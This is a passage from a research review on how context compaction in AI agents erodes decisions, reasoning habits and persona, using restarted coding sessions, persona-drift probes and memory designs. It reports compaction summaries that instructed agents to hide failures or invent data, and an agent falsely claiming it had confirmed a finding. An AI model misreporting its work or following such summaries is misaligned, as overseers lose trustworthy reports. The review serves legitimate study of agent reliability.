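False permissions often had a different source. In 18 of 42 cases from the later tests, someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it. Dana similarly considered the second model as a grader before rejecting it. If a summary recorded only that she had considered it, the simulation might treat that as her plan. This could be worse than losing the episode, since an agent with no record of a decision might at least reconsider the question.

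These additions had mixed effects on later behaviour, but Chu prevented most of them by replacing a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," with one that explained where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%. Vague lines in a persona document might cause similar problems. If the document only says that Dana distrusts easy metrics, the simulation could guess at specific objections she has never made, and a summary could then record them as hers.

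Chu also cites an OpenAI report on more serious additions to summaries during training. Graders flagged 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. A simulated researcher who inherited such a summary would have a reason to act dishonestly that didn't come from the person she is based on.

### From instructions to habits

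Of the things researchers have measured in summaries, instructions about how to work are the most similar to reasoning habits. Both affect how an agent reaches a result, often without changing what the result looks like. If real summaries lose about a third of the instructions that users state explicitly, we might expect them to lose even more of a person's reasoning habits, since nobody states those.

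The proposed remedies for lost instructions would do little to preserve habits. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of constraints by having a small model collect them in a separate list, but that model extracts them only from the user's messages. *Governance Decay* (2026) protects rules by pinning them outside the summary. It explicitly excludes implicit constraints, because the method requires a rule that can be quoted.

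However, a lost instruction may not be recorded anywhere outside the original context, while a model may be able to re-create a lost habit from Dana's papers if the scaffold reloads them. Her files could also help. A model can learn more about how she works from a folder full of failed counterexamples than it can learn from most code about how the programmer wanted it written.

Each time the agent acts on a habit, it also adds new evidence of that habit to its context. In the software histories that Wang and colleagues audited, agents sometimes restated a constraint while working, so even a method that kept only the last five turns retained 17.5% of the constraints, compared with almost none of those inserted at the start of a history. Scaffolds that leave recent turns unchanged could likewise preserve some of Dana's habits, as long as the simulation still acts on them. Once it stops, there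 will be fewer examples for new summaries to include.

We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how much of Dana would survive. They are most relevant to her decision about the grader, which she stated once and the persona document can't restore, and least relevant to her habit of looking for counterexamples. The simulation might keep that habit even if a summary omits it, so a tester would have to watch what the agent does after a compaction.

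## Whether an agent keeps to its own decisions after compaction

An agent might make the same decision again even if the summary omits it, or it might read a decision in the summary and not act on it. The only way to find out whether it keeps to its decisions is to let it continue. Woolford and Suzuki did this with one ordinary coding session, which they restarted more than 250 times from the same point.

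### The saved session

The agent ran in Pi on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and worked for a user played by another model. When the user copied text from Pi with the mouse, the pasted text had stray line breaks and spaces. The user wanted to know why, and wanted an ordinary Pi extension, or add-on, that fixed at least one case.

While reading Pi's code, the agent noticed that Pi gives extensions access to the object that runs its terminal display. An extension could therefore intercept Pi's copy function and clean up the text before it reaches the clipboard. The agent settled on this plan only in its reasoning and went on to check the details.

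After the compaction, the agent called this approach impossible and built a workaround instead. When the user objected to the workaround, the agent found the same approach again in its next turn, so it could have found it earlier.

The moment just before that compaction makes a good test because the agent had chosen a plan but hadn't written any of the extension, so it couldn't recover the plan from its files. The code it wrote next would show whether it had stuck to the plan.

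### Restarting from the same point

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session and its files at that moment. They then started forked runs, which are copies that continue from the saved point, and varied only what happened to the history. Each run ended when the agent handed control back to the user or after 90 minutes, with a longer limit for the slower uncompacted runs.

A run counted as keeping the plan if its finished code intercepted Pi's own mouse copying. A separate command for clean copying didn't count, even if it was done well. Three copies of Claude Opus judged each run from the code and the final message, without knowing which method the run had used, and they agreed every time.

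| Model | What the agent continued from | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | The full history, without compaction | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Qwen | transparent-compact-pi: the agent's visible prose word for word, guidance, and a tool for searching the full record | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Qwen | The same without the guidance | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Qwen | The same with guidance, but a search tool that can't return old reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
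| Qwen | pi-vcc: a mechanical digest with a search tool | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Qwen | Pi's model-written summary | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | transparent-compact-pi without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's model-written summary | 0 of 20 (0%) |

With the digest or the summary, the agent dropped the plan in nearly two thirds of runs. With the word-for-word record, it dropped the plan about half as often. If the record were no better than the other two methods, improvements this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and compared with the summary it could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 50 percentage points.

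The uncompacted runs help with a question that users' complaints left open, which is whether compaction or the sheer length of the history makes agents change course. Without compaction, the text in the context window typically grew to almost 300,000 tokens, and the agent still kept the plan every time. In this session, then, length alone wasn't the cause. (These runs needed a slightly different version of the model to fit the longer history. Ten runs of transparent-compact-pi on that version kept the plan seven times, about the same rate as before.)

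Woolford and Suzuki also tested transparent-compact-pi with parts missing, because it combines several features. They first took out the guidance, which tells the agent what the compaction removed, that its earlier claims may need checking, and how to search the full record. Without it, the agent kept the plan in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The guidance did change what the agents searched for. With it, eight of their 37 searches concerned the design or an earlier decision, and six of those returned the plan from the old reasoning. Five of the six agents adopted the plan at once and built it. The sixth searched late, when it had already settled on another approach. Without the guidance, the agents also made 37 searches, but none concerned the design.

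In the other variant, the search tool could no longer return the agent's reasoning, which was the only place the agent had stated the plan. The agent still kept to the plan in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the digest and the summary combined. So access to old reasoning can't explain the whole advantage.

In the last experiment, GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted OpenAI model, took over Qwen's session at the same point. The gap was even larger, although a different model had begun the work. The comparison left out the digest because it had cut the user's request short without marking the cut, so in five of ten trial runs Terra stopped to ask the user to finish the message.

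### Old doubts without their answers

In the main comparison, 56 of the compacted runs dropped the plan. In 35 of them, the agent had come to believe that an extension couldn't intercept Pi's copying. Before compaction, it had raised the same doubt and answered it in the same stretch of reasoning.

Six of the 15 uncompacted agents also wondered again whether the plan was possible or too fragile, but all six settled the question in favour of the plan, mostly within a step or two. The doubt is easier to reconstruct than the answer, since anyone reading Pi's code might wonder whether an extension can or should alter it. An agent that has lost both is therefore likely to get the doubt back first, and may never reach the answer.

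Philosophers in the tradition of Michael Bratman treat an intention as a commitment that a person doesn't reopen without a new reason. Woolford and Suzuki describe the agent's decision as this kind of commitment, which the agent reconsidered even though it had learned nothing new.

A missing fact doesn't fully explain the change. In five of the runs that continued from a summary, the agent rediscovered that extensions can reach the display object but still claimed that nothing could intercept the copying. Other agents changed their priorities. One worked out the plan again and called it "the real fix", but left it for later and built a tool for picking lines to copy instead. Another rejected the plan because it wouldn't be a "normal" extension, a stricter reading of the user's request than it had used before the compaction.

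### Mistaking the summary's verdict for one's own

A summary can also contradict the agent's conclusion. In the main comparison, all 35 model-written summaries contained something negative about intercepting Pi's copying, and 26 ruled it out, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Pi's summariser did not receive the agent's reasoning, so the long investigation it was summarising had no stated result, and it added one of its own.

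In 31 of the 35 runs, the agent acknowledged that it was working from a second-hand account, either by mentioning the compaction or by referring to the summary or its earlier work as something reported to it. In 12 runs, the agent doubted a particular claim and checked it, almost always one about trailing spaces that a quick test could resolve. Agents treated the verdict on the plan as settled, and some took it for their own finding. One agent wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", though it had not confirmed this.

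Woolford and Suzuki compare this to choice blindness in people. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose between two options, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen one for the other. Most participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

The Qwen runs don't support the idea that false verdicts in the summaries caused agents to abandon their plans. The claims in a summary had no clear link to what the agent went on to build, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen steps. With Terra, every summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copying, and the agent dropped the plan in every run. Without a successful Terra run for comparison, we can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the information the summaries left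 out.

Claude Code has produced a similar error. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents sessions in which a command timed out after printing only part of its output. The summaries recorded that output as a confirmed result, and Claude Code accepted it in later sessions without checking. A simulated researcher could inherit a false experimental result this way, which would distort her work even if her opinions and habits were intact.

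Agents may also check less when old material is summarized than when it is cut out. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted how often coding agents went back to files they had already opened. Without compaction, agents did this about 11 times per task. Three methods that cut out old tool results raised the number by about four to five, but a summary raised it by only 2.4. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that agents look again when they can see that something is missing, but are less likely to when they have a plausible paraphrase. The summary may also have contained what the agents would otherwise have looked up.

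### How a decision survives without its statement

In the runs without access to old reasoning, the agent often kept a plan that it could no longer read anywhere. According to Woolford and Suzuki, a decision can survive compaction through its explicit statement, which here existed only in the reasoning, or through its traces in what the agent wrote and did afterwards. Right after deciding, the agent wrote openly that it would check how extensions connect to the display object, then searched the code for that connection. Its later work proceeded as if the connection existed.

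The word-for-word record contained that remark and those searches. In 28 of the 70 runs, the agent quoted or paraphrased the remark after the compaction, and it kept the plan in 21 of those runs (75%). It kept the plan in 19 of the other 42 (45%). From the digest, an agent could see that it had read Pi's copying code, but not what it had concluded from it.

What the agent already had in mind seems to have affected how it read that code. From the same lines, one agent concluded that Pi fixes the copy function when it starts and that extensions can't change it, while another saw a function it could replace. Across the five compaction set-ups with Qwen, agents kept the plan in 65 of 76 runs (86%) when they mentioned it before rereading the code, compared with 38 of 86 (44%) when they reread the code without having mentioned it.

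Woolford and Suzuki didn't specify this comparison in advance, and they didn't control which agents had the plan in mind. An agent that happened to be reasoning well might both mention the plan early and carry it out. But the difference appears within each of the five set-ups, so it doesn't come only from mixing good compaction methods with bad ones.

### How far one session can be trusted

Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, and they have found only a handful of similar cases, none as clear. The percentages therefore don't measure how often agents abandon their decisions. The agent had also stated its plan only in its reasoning, which put Pi's summariser at a disadvantage. If the plan had been in the visible text, the summariser might well have listed it under key decisions. The runs typically included only two compactions, and weeks of work would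 need far more.

Woolford also designed transparent-compact-pi, which is a possible conflict of interest. Registering the hypotheses in advance and hiding the method from the judges reduces that problem. In an earlier study of his, transparent-compact-pi's advantage over Pi's summary in retaining facts and commitments shrank when the agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model. The Terra result shows that a large gap can occur outside small local models, but not that the gap would be large for the strongest models.

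### Whether the agent still finishes its task

Most tests of compaction measure whether the agent completes its task afterwards. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped one run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish from the condensed version, using no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average across twelve summarising models, and in 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

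These figures probably overstate the harm. Even an agent with its full history might need a few more actions on a second attempt, which would count as failure here. The histories in the coding tasks were also so short that a tenth of one was only a few hundred tokens.

Success depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. In web-search tasks, where the findings existed only in the history, the success rate fell from 53% after early compactions to 35% after late ones. In coding tasks, it rose from 64% to 86% because more of the work was already in the files. Agents that had those files but neither the history nor a summary still finished 72% of coding tasks after late compactions.

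This helps explain why compaction hardly affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the tests by Salle and colleagues. Those agents had hours to work and could reread their files, so losing part of the history might slow them down without making them fail the task. Compaction had a larger effect on GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window. It scored about 0.60 on reproducing research papers when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it started at 160,000. Across all the benchmarks, its scores began to fall after about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4 showed no decline even after 16.

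An agent can evidently do well on some coding tasks without remembering most of its earlier decisions. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that, at each compaction, keeps shortened excerpts from the latest stretch of history and discards whatever remained from earlier stretches. With this method, Kimi K2.6 solved 61% of a set of terminal tasks, compared with 59% with the full history and 55% with summaries.

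Other repair tasks do depend on the history. Woolford and Suzuki cite a separate benchmark with almost the same name, *Compact-Bench* by Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in which agents continue the same half-finished repair from either the full history or a summary. With some summaries, agents failed at repairs that they completed with the full history, even though the summaries named the right file and contained most or all of the code needed for the fix. These summaries had lost information about progress, such as what the agent had already tried and ruled out.

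Chen and colleagues also had a model label the errors behind failed attempts in their tests. In roughly half of these attempts, the summary presented a tentative idea as settled. In one task, all twelve summaries contained the crucial fact, but the agent finished quickly or ran out of actions depending on how certain the summary made that fact appear. By contrast, at most 3.6% of failures involved a summary that dropped or reopened a question the history had explicitly settled. Yet the agents reopened settled questions in 30% of the failed attempts where this could have happened, so recording the answer in the summary evidently doesn't always stop an agent from asking again.

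Abandoning an earlier decision sometimes helps. In one search task, the agent had spent 145 rounds on the wrong people. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary highlighted two search results that the agent had never followed up, and the agent then finished in three actions, compared with another 49 in the original run. A simulated person shouldn't be expected to keep every decision either, since the real person would sometimes change her mind. Comparing the simulation with uncompacted copies is a better test, because they show which decisions it would have reconsidered anyway.

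### The grader and the counterexamples

None of these experiments involved a simulated individual, so applying them to Dana is inference. The agent in the saved session had chosen to build something, and that choice left traces in its searches and remarks. Dana had instead ruled out the second model as a grader, so she didn't use it, and two of her five settings still have no grading method. Her decision has probably left few traces, so whether she keeps to it after compaction depends almost entirely on whether it is stated explicitly.

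If a compaction removes that statement, the coding case suggests that the agent will think of the obvious idea, using a second model, more readily than Dana's objection to it. A strong model might well think of the objection again, but nothing in Dana's results folder would point to it, whereas the coding agents could work out their plan by rereading Pi's code.

If a summary instead listed the second model as the planned grader, the simulation might take this for Dana's own conclusion and defend it, as some of the coding agents did with the verdict on their plan. However, the five agents that recovered their plan early all acted on it, so a single sentence giving Dana's decision and her reason might be enough, as long as the simulation reads it before it starts choosing a grader.

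Her habit of looking for counterexamples, by contrast, has many traces but no explicit statement. The runs without access to old reasoning suggest that traces can be enough to preserve a trait if the record keeps her prose word for word.

Even a full set of examples might not preserve the habit, though. The traces in the coding session all pointed to one next step, and the agent still missed it in 30 of 70 runs. Dana's simulation would have to apply her habit to new claims. A search tool would probably also be less useful for a habit than for a decision. A simulation that notices it has no grading method has a reason to look up what it decided about grading, but nothing would prompt it to look up how it usually tests a claim.

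## Whether compaction changes an agent's persona

Compaction could change an agent's persona, the manner and character it shows across many different answers. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale with the default assistant in real coding sessions. Two smaller experiments gave agents fictional characters and compared a full history with a condensed one. Nobody appears to have made that comparison with a simulation of a real person doing extended work.

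### Questions put to discarded copies

Twenty-nine people donated 57 of their sessions with Claude Code or Codex, which ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most were software work, and eight were research or writing. Forty-two sessions contained at least one compaction, for a total of 169 compactions.

Ding and colleagues questioned an agent without disturbing its work. They copied the text of a session up to a chosen point, added a probe (a test question), recorded a model's answer and discarded the copy, so no answer could influence a later one. The 25 probes cover five areas and include "Who are you?", "Do you ever get tired?", "What's your favorite book?", "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" The main results use only the five probes about the agent as a programmer.

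Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how closely it resembled one from the usual cautious assistant. An answer that disclaims any personal preference scores 3, and one that picks Python and gives a reason scores 0. The judge's prompt included the question and the answer but not the preceding text.

Any long text might change how a model answers. Ding and colleagues therefore also asked each question after a control text, meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The drift gap compares the two:

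drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means the real session made the model sound less like the usual assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, so its drift gap was 0.83.

### A shift within a few steps

To compare models, Ding and colleagues chose one session of 9,643 steps and cut it at 12 points. They gave the probes to 23 models from ten organisations, and 17 of the models shifted by at least 0.30, though one of the 17, Kimi K2.6, was tested at only one point. Factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" showed no gap for 21 of the 22 models that got them, so the models weren't just answering worse in general.

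Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the agent in that session, so most of the 23 models were reading another model's words as their own earlier turns. Some of them may have copied its manner. If they did, that would be a mildly encouraging sign that a simulated person's traits can survive, because it would mean a model picks up a voice from the text in its context window, even when it was trained to have a different one.

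Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of only −0.05, but it had scored just 0.88 after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Its manner evidently did change in a way that the 0-to-3 score didn't capture. When told to output one command with no introduction, it typically gave answers almost eight times as long after the real session as after filler.

The shift appeared within the first 25 steps. The first compaction in this session came at step 1,338, so compaction can't have started the shift. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25.

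### Before and after a compaction

For the compaction test, Ding and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 57 sessions. Its average drift gap was 0.165, much smaller than Haiku's. They measured the gap before and after each of the 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019). They had decided in advance that any change within 0.08 of zero was negligible, so they conclude that compaction neither resets the shift nor adds to it. In the session used to compare models, the gaps of four Claude models also rose about as often as they fell over the first five compactions.

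This is fairly good evidence that compaction doesn't push the assistant further from its usual manner. It is weaker evidence that compaction doesn't partly undo the shift, because the margin of 0.08 is about half of Sonnet 5's whole gap. The interval rules out a complete reset, which would have changed the gap by roughly −0.165, but not a reset of nearly half.

The timing of the snapshots also matters. In the session for which Ding and colleagues list exact positions, they took each snapshot about 100 steps after the compaction. They normally gave the model around 30,000 characters of text (6,000 to 10,000 tokens). If those were the latest characters, a hundred steps of new work could easily have filled them, and the model might not have seen the summary. A check with the full text found almost no change over a whole session (+0.01), but the interval was wide (−0.17 to +0.18). Neither result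 shows how the agent behaves in its first few steps after a compaction, when a simulated person would depend most on the summary.

The average over 169 compactions comes from Sonnet 5 alone, and other models might also respond differently. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured three newer models on ten of the sessions. Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model they tested, at 1.20, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. Opus 4.8 had scored 0.04 two months earlier, so the gap can differ greatly between versions. A model that shifts as much as Opus 5 could change more in either direction when its history changes.

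### A reminder of 78 tokens

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the usual manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. In part of it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the rest, they showed it how to answer a request with only a command.

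Any fresh, orderly exchange might have a similar effect. As placebos, the researchers inserted exchanges of the same shape about unrelated things, such as converting kilometres to metres. These are the results for Sonnet 5 on ten sessions:

| What came between the session and the question | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
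| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions without the example, given before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos recovered 0.36 to 0.62 points, so part of the effect comes from any structured interruption. The reminder added about 0.9 points more than the unit-conversion placebo, and the advantage remained 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal helped much less, and its effect faded. For an agent simulating someone, this suggests that repeating the task helps less than repeating who the agent is supposed to be.

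However, the reminder almost contains the answers. A model that has just been told it has no aesthetic preferences will probably say so when asked what kind of code it finds most beautiful. The reminder also overshoots. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler but 3.00 with the reminder, so it was more like the textbook assistant than it had been without any coding session. A similar reminder for Dana, such as "you are sceptical of claims that effects carry over", might make the simulation more sceptical than she is. It would also restore only the opinions that someone had written down.

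The reminder's position also mattered. Placing its identity statement in the system prompt instead of a recent message lowered the score for all four Claude models in that test, including a drop from 3.00 to 2.57 for Sonnet 4.5. So even though compaction can't change a persona document in the system prompt, the agent's recent work may influence its behavior more than the document does.

### What the scores can support

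The measured size of the shift depends on which model scores the answers. Ding and colleagues had five judge models from different families rescore the answers from all the sessions. The average gap was +0.166 with the Claude judge but −0.116 with the GPT judge, which would mean that the sessions made Sonnet 5 more like the usual assistant. The consensus of all five was +0.037, close to nothing on a scale of 0 to 3. The judges did agree on which models shifted most, and some of the evidence needs no judge, such as longer answers to a request for one command. So something about the models' manner does change, but a figure like 0.165 is not strong evidence of how much, and the change of −0.03 relies on the same Claude judge.

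The shift also depends little on the particular session. When Ding and colleagues replaced the real text with a shuffled version or with text from someone else's session, the models shifted by about the same amount. Text from real work seems to loosen the assistant's manner, whatever the work was about.

The models hardly changed their answers about who they were. For the six models on which Ding and colleagues compare the areas, the gap was only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?", against 0.61 for questions about programming and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. A model that had named Python as its favourite language would still correctly introduce itself as an AI. "Persona drift" is too dramatic a name for this change, which is mainly that the assistant stops disclaiming preferences and states some.

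### From the default assistant to Dana

These results are evidence against compaction as a general cause of persona change. If replacing a history with a summary were enough to change an agent's persona, for instance because the summary is in another voice, 169 real compactions should have shown some sign of it. Sonnet 5 had also moved away from the default assistant's manner, and it kept most of that shift after compaction. This is relevant to Dana's simulation because the main worry there is that it will revert to the default assistant.

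But even if the compaction had completely removed the shifted manner, a hundred steps of new work could have brought it back, since an unrelated session produces the same shift. Ordinary work wouldn't bring back Dana's 10% estimate or her reason for rejecting the second model as a grader.

Compaction is also especially unlikely to change the default assistant's manner, because training put it in the weights. Dana's recent conclusions may exist only in the history, so a test on the default assistant would not detect their loss.

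The probes have the same limitation, since none of them covers opinions the agent formed during the session. An agent could lose every such opinion, or abandon an earlier decision as the coding agents in the restarted session did, and still get the same score when asked whether it has a favourite book.

If the assistant's trained manner can shift within 25 steps, a character that comes from a prompt, as in Dana's case, could plausibly shift that fast too, long before any compaction. A tester who compared the simulation on day one with the simulation after its fifth compaction would then blame compaction for a change that the work had caused.

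### Characters with a condensed past

The comparisons of full and summarised records for real people concern survey answers, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes that evidence as mixed. Two experiments with fictional characters compared a full history with a condensed one over a long interaction, and the condensed history did better in both.

In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) ran pairs of characters with set ages, occupations and personalities through 40 consecutive social episodes. In some, one character had to persuade the other to give to a charity. Each character received either the full text of every earlier episode or a 200 to 300 word summary of each one. GPT-4 rated the characters' believability from 0 to 10.

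With the complete text, all three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1) became less believable as the episodes went on, and GPT-4o declined fastest. The models referred to past conversations as if those were current and sometimes confused themselves with the other character. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed near the top of the believability scale throughout, and Llama declined less than it had with the complete text.

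Condensing a history can help a model stay in character by removing text that confuses it. This may matter less now, because all three models are old and newer ones generally handle long inputs better. The believability score also only partly measures whether a model stays in character. A model lost five of its ten points for each fault it showed from a list of eight, which included departing from the character's assigned traits, but also repeating a sentence and failing to leave once the conversation had achieved its purpose.

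Summarizing was also easier here than it would be for Dana. Each character's profile stayed in the prompt, so the summaries didn't need to include it. A model wrote each summary once, from the full text of one episode, and never condensed it again. Its instructions were to give an overview, useful negotiating tactics and facts about the *other* character. The study didn't test whether a character still held an opinion it had formed itself twenty episodes earlier.

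Goel and Zhu then added five harder scenarios that required knowledge of earlier episodes. The models, still working from summaries, remained just as believable but achieved their goals much less often, while people did not get worse in the same scenarios. The models didn't have the full text of those episodes, so we can't tell whether it would have helped. Still, the result shows that a character can stay convincing without making good use of its past. Dana's simulation could likewise sound like her while choosing the grader she had rejected.

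*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment. Every ten turns, a separate model call updated a short record of the character's identity, speaking style, values, limits and recent commitments. The agent then answered using only that record and the latest turns. In the comparison version, the agent had the original persona prompt and the whole dialogue.

Over 100 turns with eight fictional roles, a judge model rated the version with the record at 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity to the character and the version with the full dialogue at 3.61. The largest difference was in style (4.38 against 3.47). Lin and colleagues also had seven agents with assigned personality traits play Werewolf, a game of accusation and persuasion, and measured how far each agent's traits moved from their targets:

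| Model | Updated record and recent turns | Fixed prompt and full dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.015 | 0.013 |

The record helped three of the four models, but the deviations are tiny if the traits range from 0 to 1, as they do elsewhere in the paper.

Besides shortening the history, the record restates the character every ten turns, much like the reminder that Ding and colleagues inserted, and this alone might explain the better ratings. Separating the two effects would take a third version with both the record and the full dialogue. *ID-RAG* (2025) also suggests that reminders help. In its simulated mayoral election, agents that looked up their own beliefs, traits and values in a separate store recalled their identity better than ordinary agents by the fourth step.

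The record is also very different from an ordinary working summary, because its writer was told to preserve the character and was given a list of the character's assigned traits, if it had any. Deployed compaction prompts contain no such instructions. Neither does the standard prompt that Chen and colleagues used in *CompAct-Bench*, which asks for key facts, decisions and tool results and relies on the scaffold to carry the system prompt over word for word. Lin and colleagues therefore showed that a condensed history can sustain a character if designed to, but not that Pi's or Claude Code's would. They also caution that results with fictional roles don't establish fidelity to real individuals.

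### Facts without the character's reading of them

A third experiment has no full-history version, but it shows what an impersonal summary might leave out. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested invented characters whose past conversations contained scattered facts that only meant something from the character's point of view. In their example, an ordinary memory system records that someone plays games late at night, whereas a psychologist would remember this as a sign of fatigue.

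Zhang and colleagues compared eight memory systems that wrote neutral notes with one they had trained to record the character's interpretations as well. The best of the eight retrieved 74% of the relevant facts, almost as many as the trained system's 77%. But none of the eight retrieved more than 41% of the interpretations, compared with 73% for the trained system. In Dana's case, a neutral note might say that the two models had learned from much the same data, while her own version would add that the grader would probably miss the same lies.

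The comparison favours the trained system, because it had learned from the same kind of material and the others had no instruction to interpret anything. Zhang and colleagues also used a single model to generate the characters, the conversations and the correct interpretations. Still, when they changed only the prompt of one neutral system to ask for interpretations, its rating for consistency with the character rose from 4.17 to 4.29 out of 5, compared with 4.37 for the trained system.

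An agent with no memory of the conversations scored 4.08 on the same scale. It still had the character's profile, which was evidently enough to make it sound mostly right. A judge who rated only how well Dana's simulation stayed in character might therefore give it nearly full marks even after compaction had removed everything she concluded during the two weeks.

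## Memory designs that could preserve the individual

Ordinary compaction prompts don't include instructions to preserve a simulated person's traits, so a scaffold meant to preserve them needs a different memory design. It would have to protect four kinds of detail, as in Dana's case: a belief, a priority, a habit, and a decision with its reason. Most tests of such designs used assistants or coding agents rather than simulated people.

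### Reloading the persona document

The simplest design sends the same description of the person with every request, outside the history, so that no summary can alter it. The best test of this design began with an accident in February 2026. Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, received scheduled messages, called heartbeats, with instructions to check for things to do. After several heartbeats, its user greeted it, and it replied that it couldn't message the user and referred to Paul as someone else.

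Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the scaffold, which put the persona in the system prompt when starting a session but left it out whenever it resumed one, although the conversation history was intact. He then recreated the fault on purpose. None of the 20 sessions that included the persona on every turn had failures, but in 37 of the 40 that included it only on the first turn, the agent failed in at least one way, such as speaking of Paul in the third person. Putting the persona back before the user's message prevented the failure in all 20 sessions where he tried it.

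Recent history also mattered. Among agents without the persona, none of 20 treated Paul as someone else after a rich exchange with a person, but eight of ten did after a single automated heartbeat message. A simulated researcher who works alone for weeks reads mostly tool results and automated messages, so her history would be closer to the heartbeat case.

The change could also be hard to notice. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, ten agents without the persona all replied normally, then all identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking.

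This is good evidence for sending the document every time, though it comes from one model and an invented assistant. Fraile Navarro tested which identity the agent spoke from but did not test whether it held that identity's opinions. Dana's persona document preserves her long-held priorities and, through her papers, some of her habits, but none of what she concluded during the run.

### Keeping her own words

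A scaffold can instead keep all of the agent's own writing in the context window and remove the bulky material around it. In the coding session that Woolford and Suzuki restarted, agents given this kind of record kept their plan nearly twice as often as agents given a summary. This design suits Dana's habit best because it keeps the examples of that habit.

Agents write much less than they read, so an agent could keep all its own words for a while before they filled the context window. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes a debugging session in which the model generated 33,834 tokens in total, less than 4% of the 912,492 in its final prompt. At that rate, an agent that worked through 110,000 tokens between compactions would add about 4,000 tokens of its own words each time, or about 120,000 after 30 compactions. Most agents would run out of space sooner,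 because one enormous browser result gave that session an unusual amount of tool output.

Franke's own method is reversible archiving. The agent picks tool results it no longer needs and replaces each with a short note, while the scaffold stores the exact original for recovery. The agent can't archive instructions or its own messages. In a second run of the debugging work, it replaced 2.2 million characters of results with fewer than 10,000 characters of notes, and the final prompt was 75% smaller. Both runs passed the two main tests. But the agent never asked for an original back, so its ability to tell when it needs one is untested. In another project, archiving saved no space, and in a third, the archiving agent scored 4 out of 12 while the agent with its full history scored 6. Each comparison used a single pair of runs.

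Even the smaller prompt was 231,951 tokens, which is too long for many context windows. A run of several weeks would still need ordinary compaction, and archiving doesn't protect the agent's messages from that. The notes also pile up. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a multilevel archive in which an agent can bundle several archived groups under one label and reopen them in stages.

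Structured eviction removes material by rule, using labels the agent supplies as it works. In *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), the agent marks each stretch of work as exploration or action and names the explorations each action relied on. When the history passes 80,000 tokens, a program removes the oldest finished actions first, since their effects are already in the files. It keeps an exploration until every action that depended on it is gone, and it never removes the user's messages. Over five runs, an agent that worked through 89 terminal tasks in a single session solved an average of 68.25%, compared with 68.40% for agents that started each task afresh.

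Those tasks were unrelated, so an agent could safely forget each one once it was finished. The result shows that the leftover history did no harm, but not that the right things survived. The order of removal is close to the reverse of what Dana needs. It protects the words of whoever commissioned her study and removes finished experiments early, including her attempts to find counterexamples. Within an exploration, it removes reasoning first, on the assumption that later steps reflect the conclusions. That assumption is risky, because the coding agents that lost their plan had stated it only in their reasoning. A developer could change the order, though, which is easier than changing what a summariser keeps.

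### A separate record of opinions

Written beliefs and decisions take up little space. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system that stores opinions separately from facts. Each opinion includes a statement with a brief rationale, a confidence from 0 to 1, when the agent formed it, and the people or things it mentions. When a question calls for a judgement, the system retrieves relevant facts and any existing opinions, the model answers, and the system saves any new or changed opinions. Dana's 10% fits this format exactly, and her decision about the grader fits it well enough.

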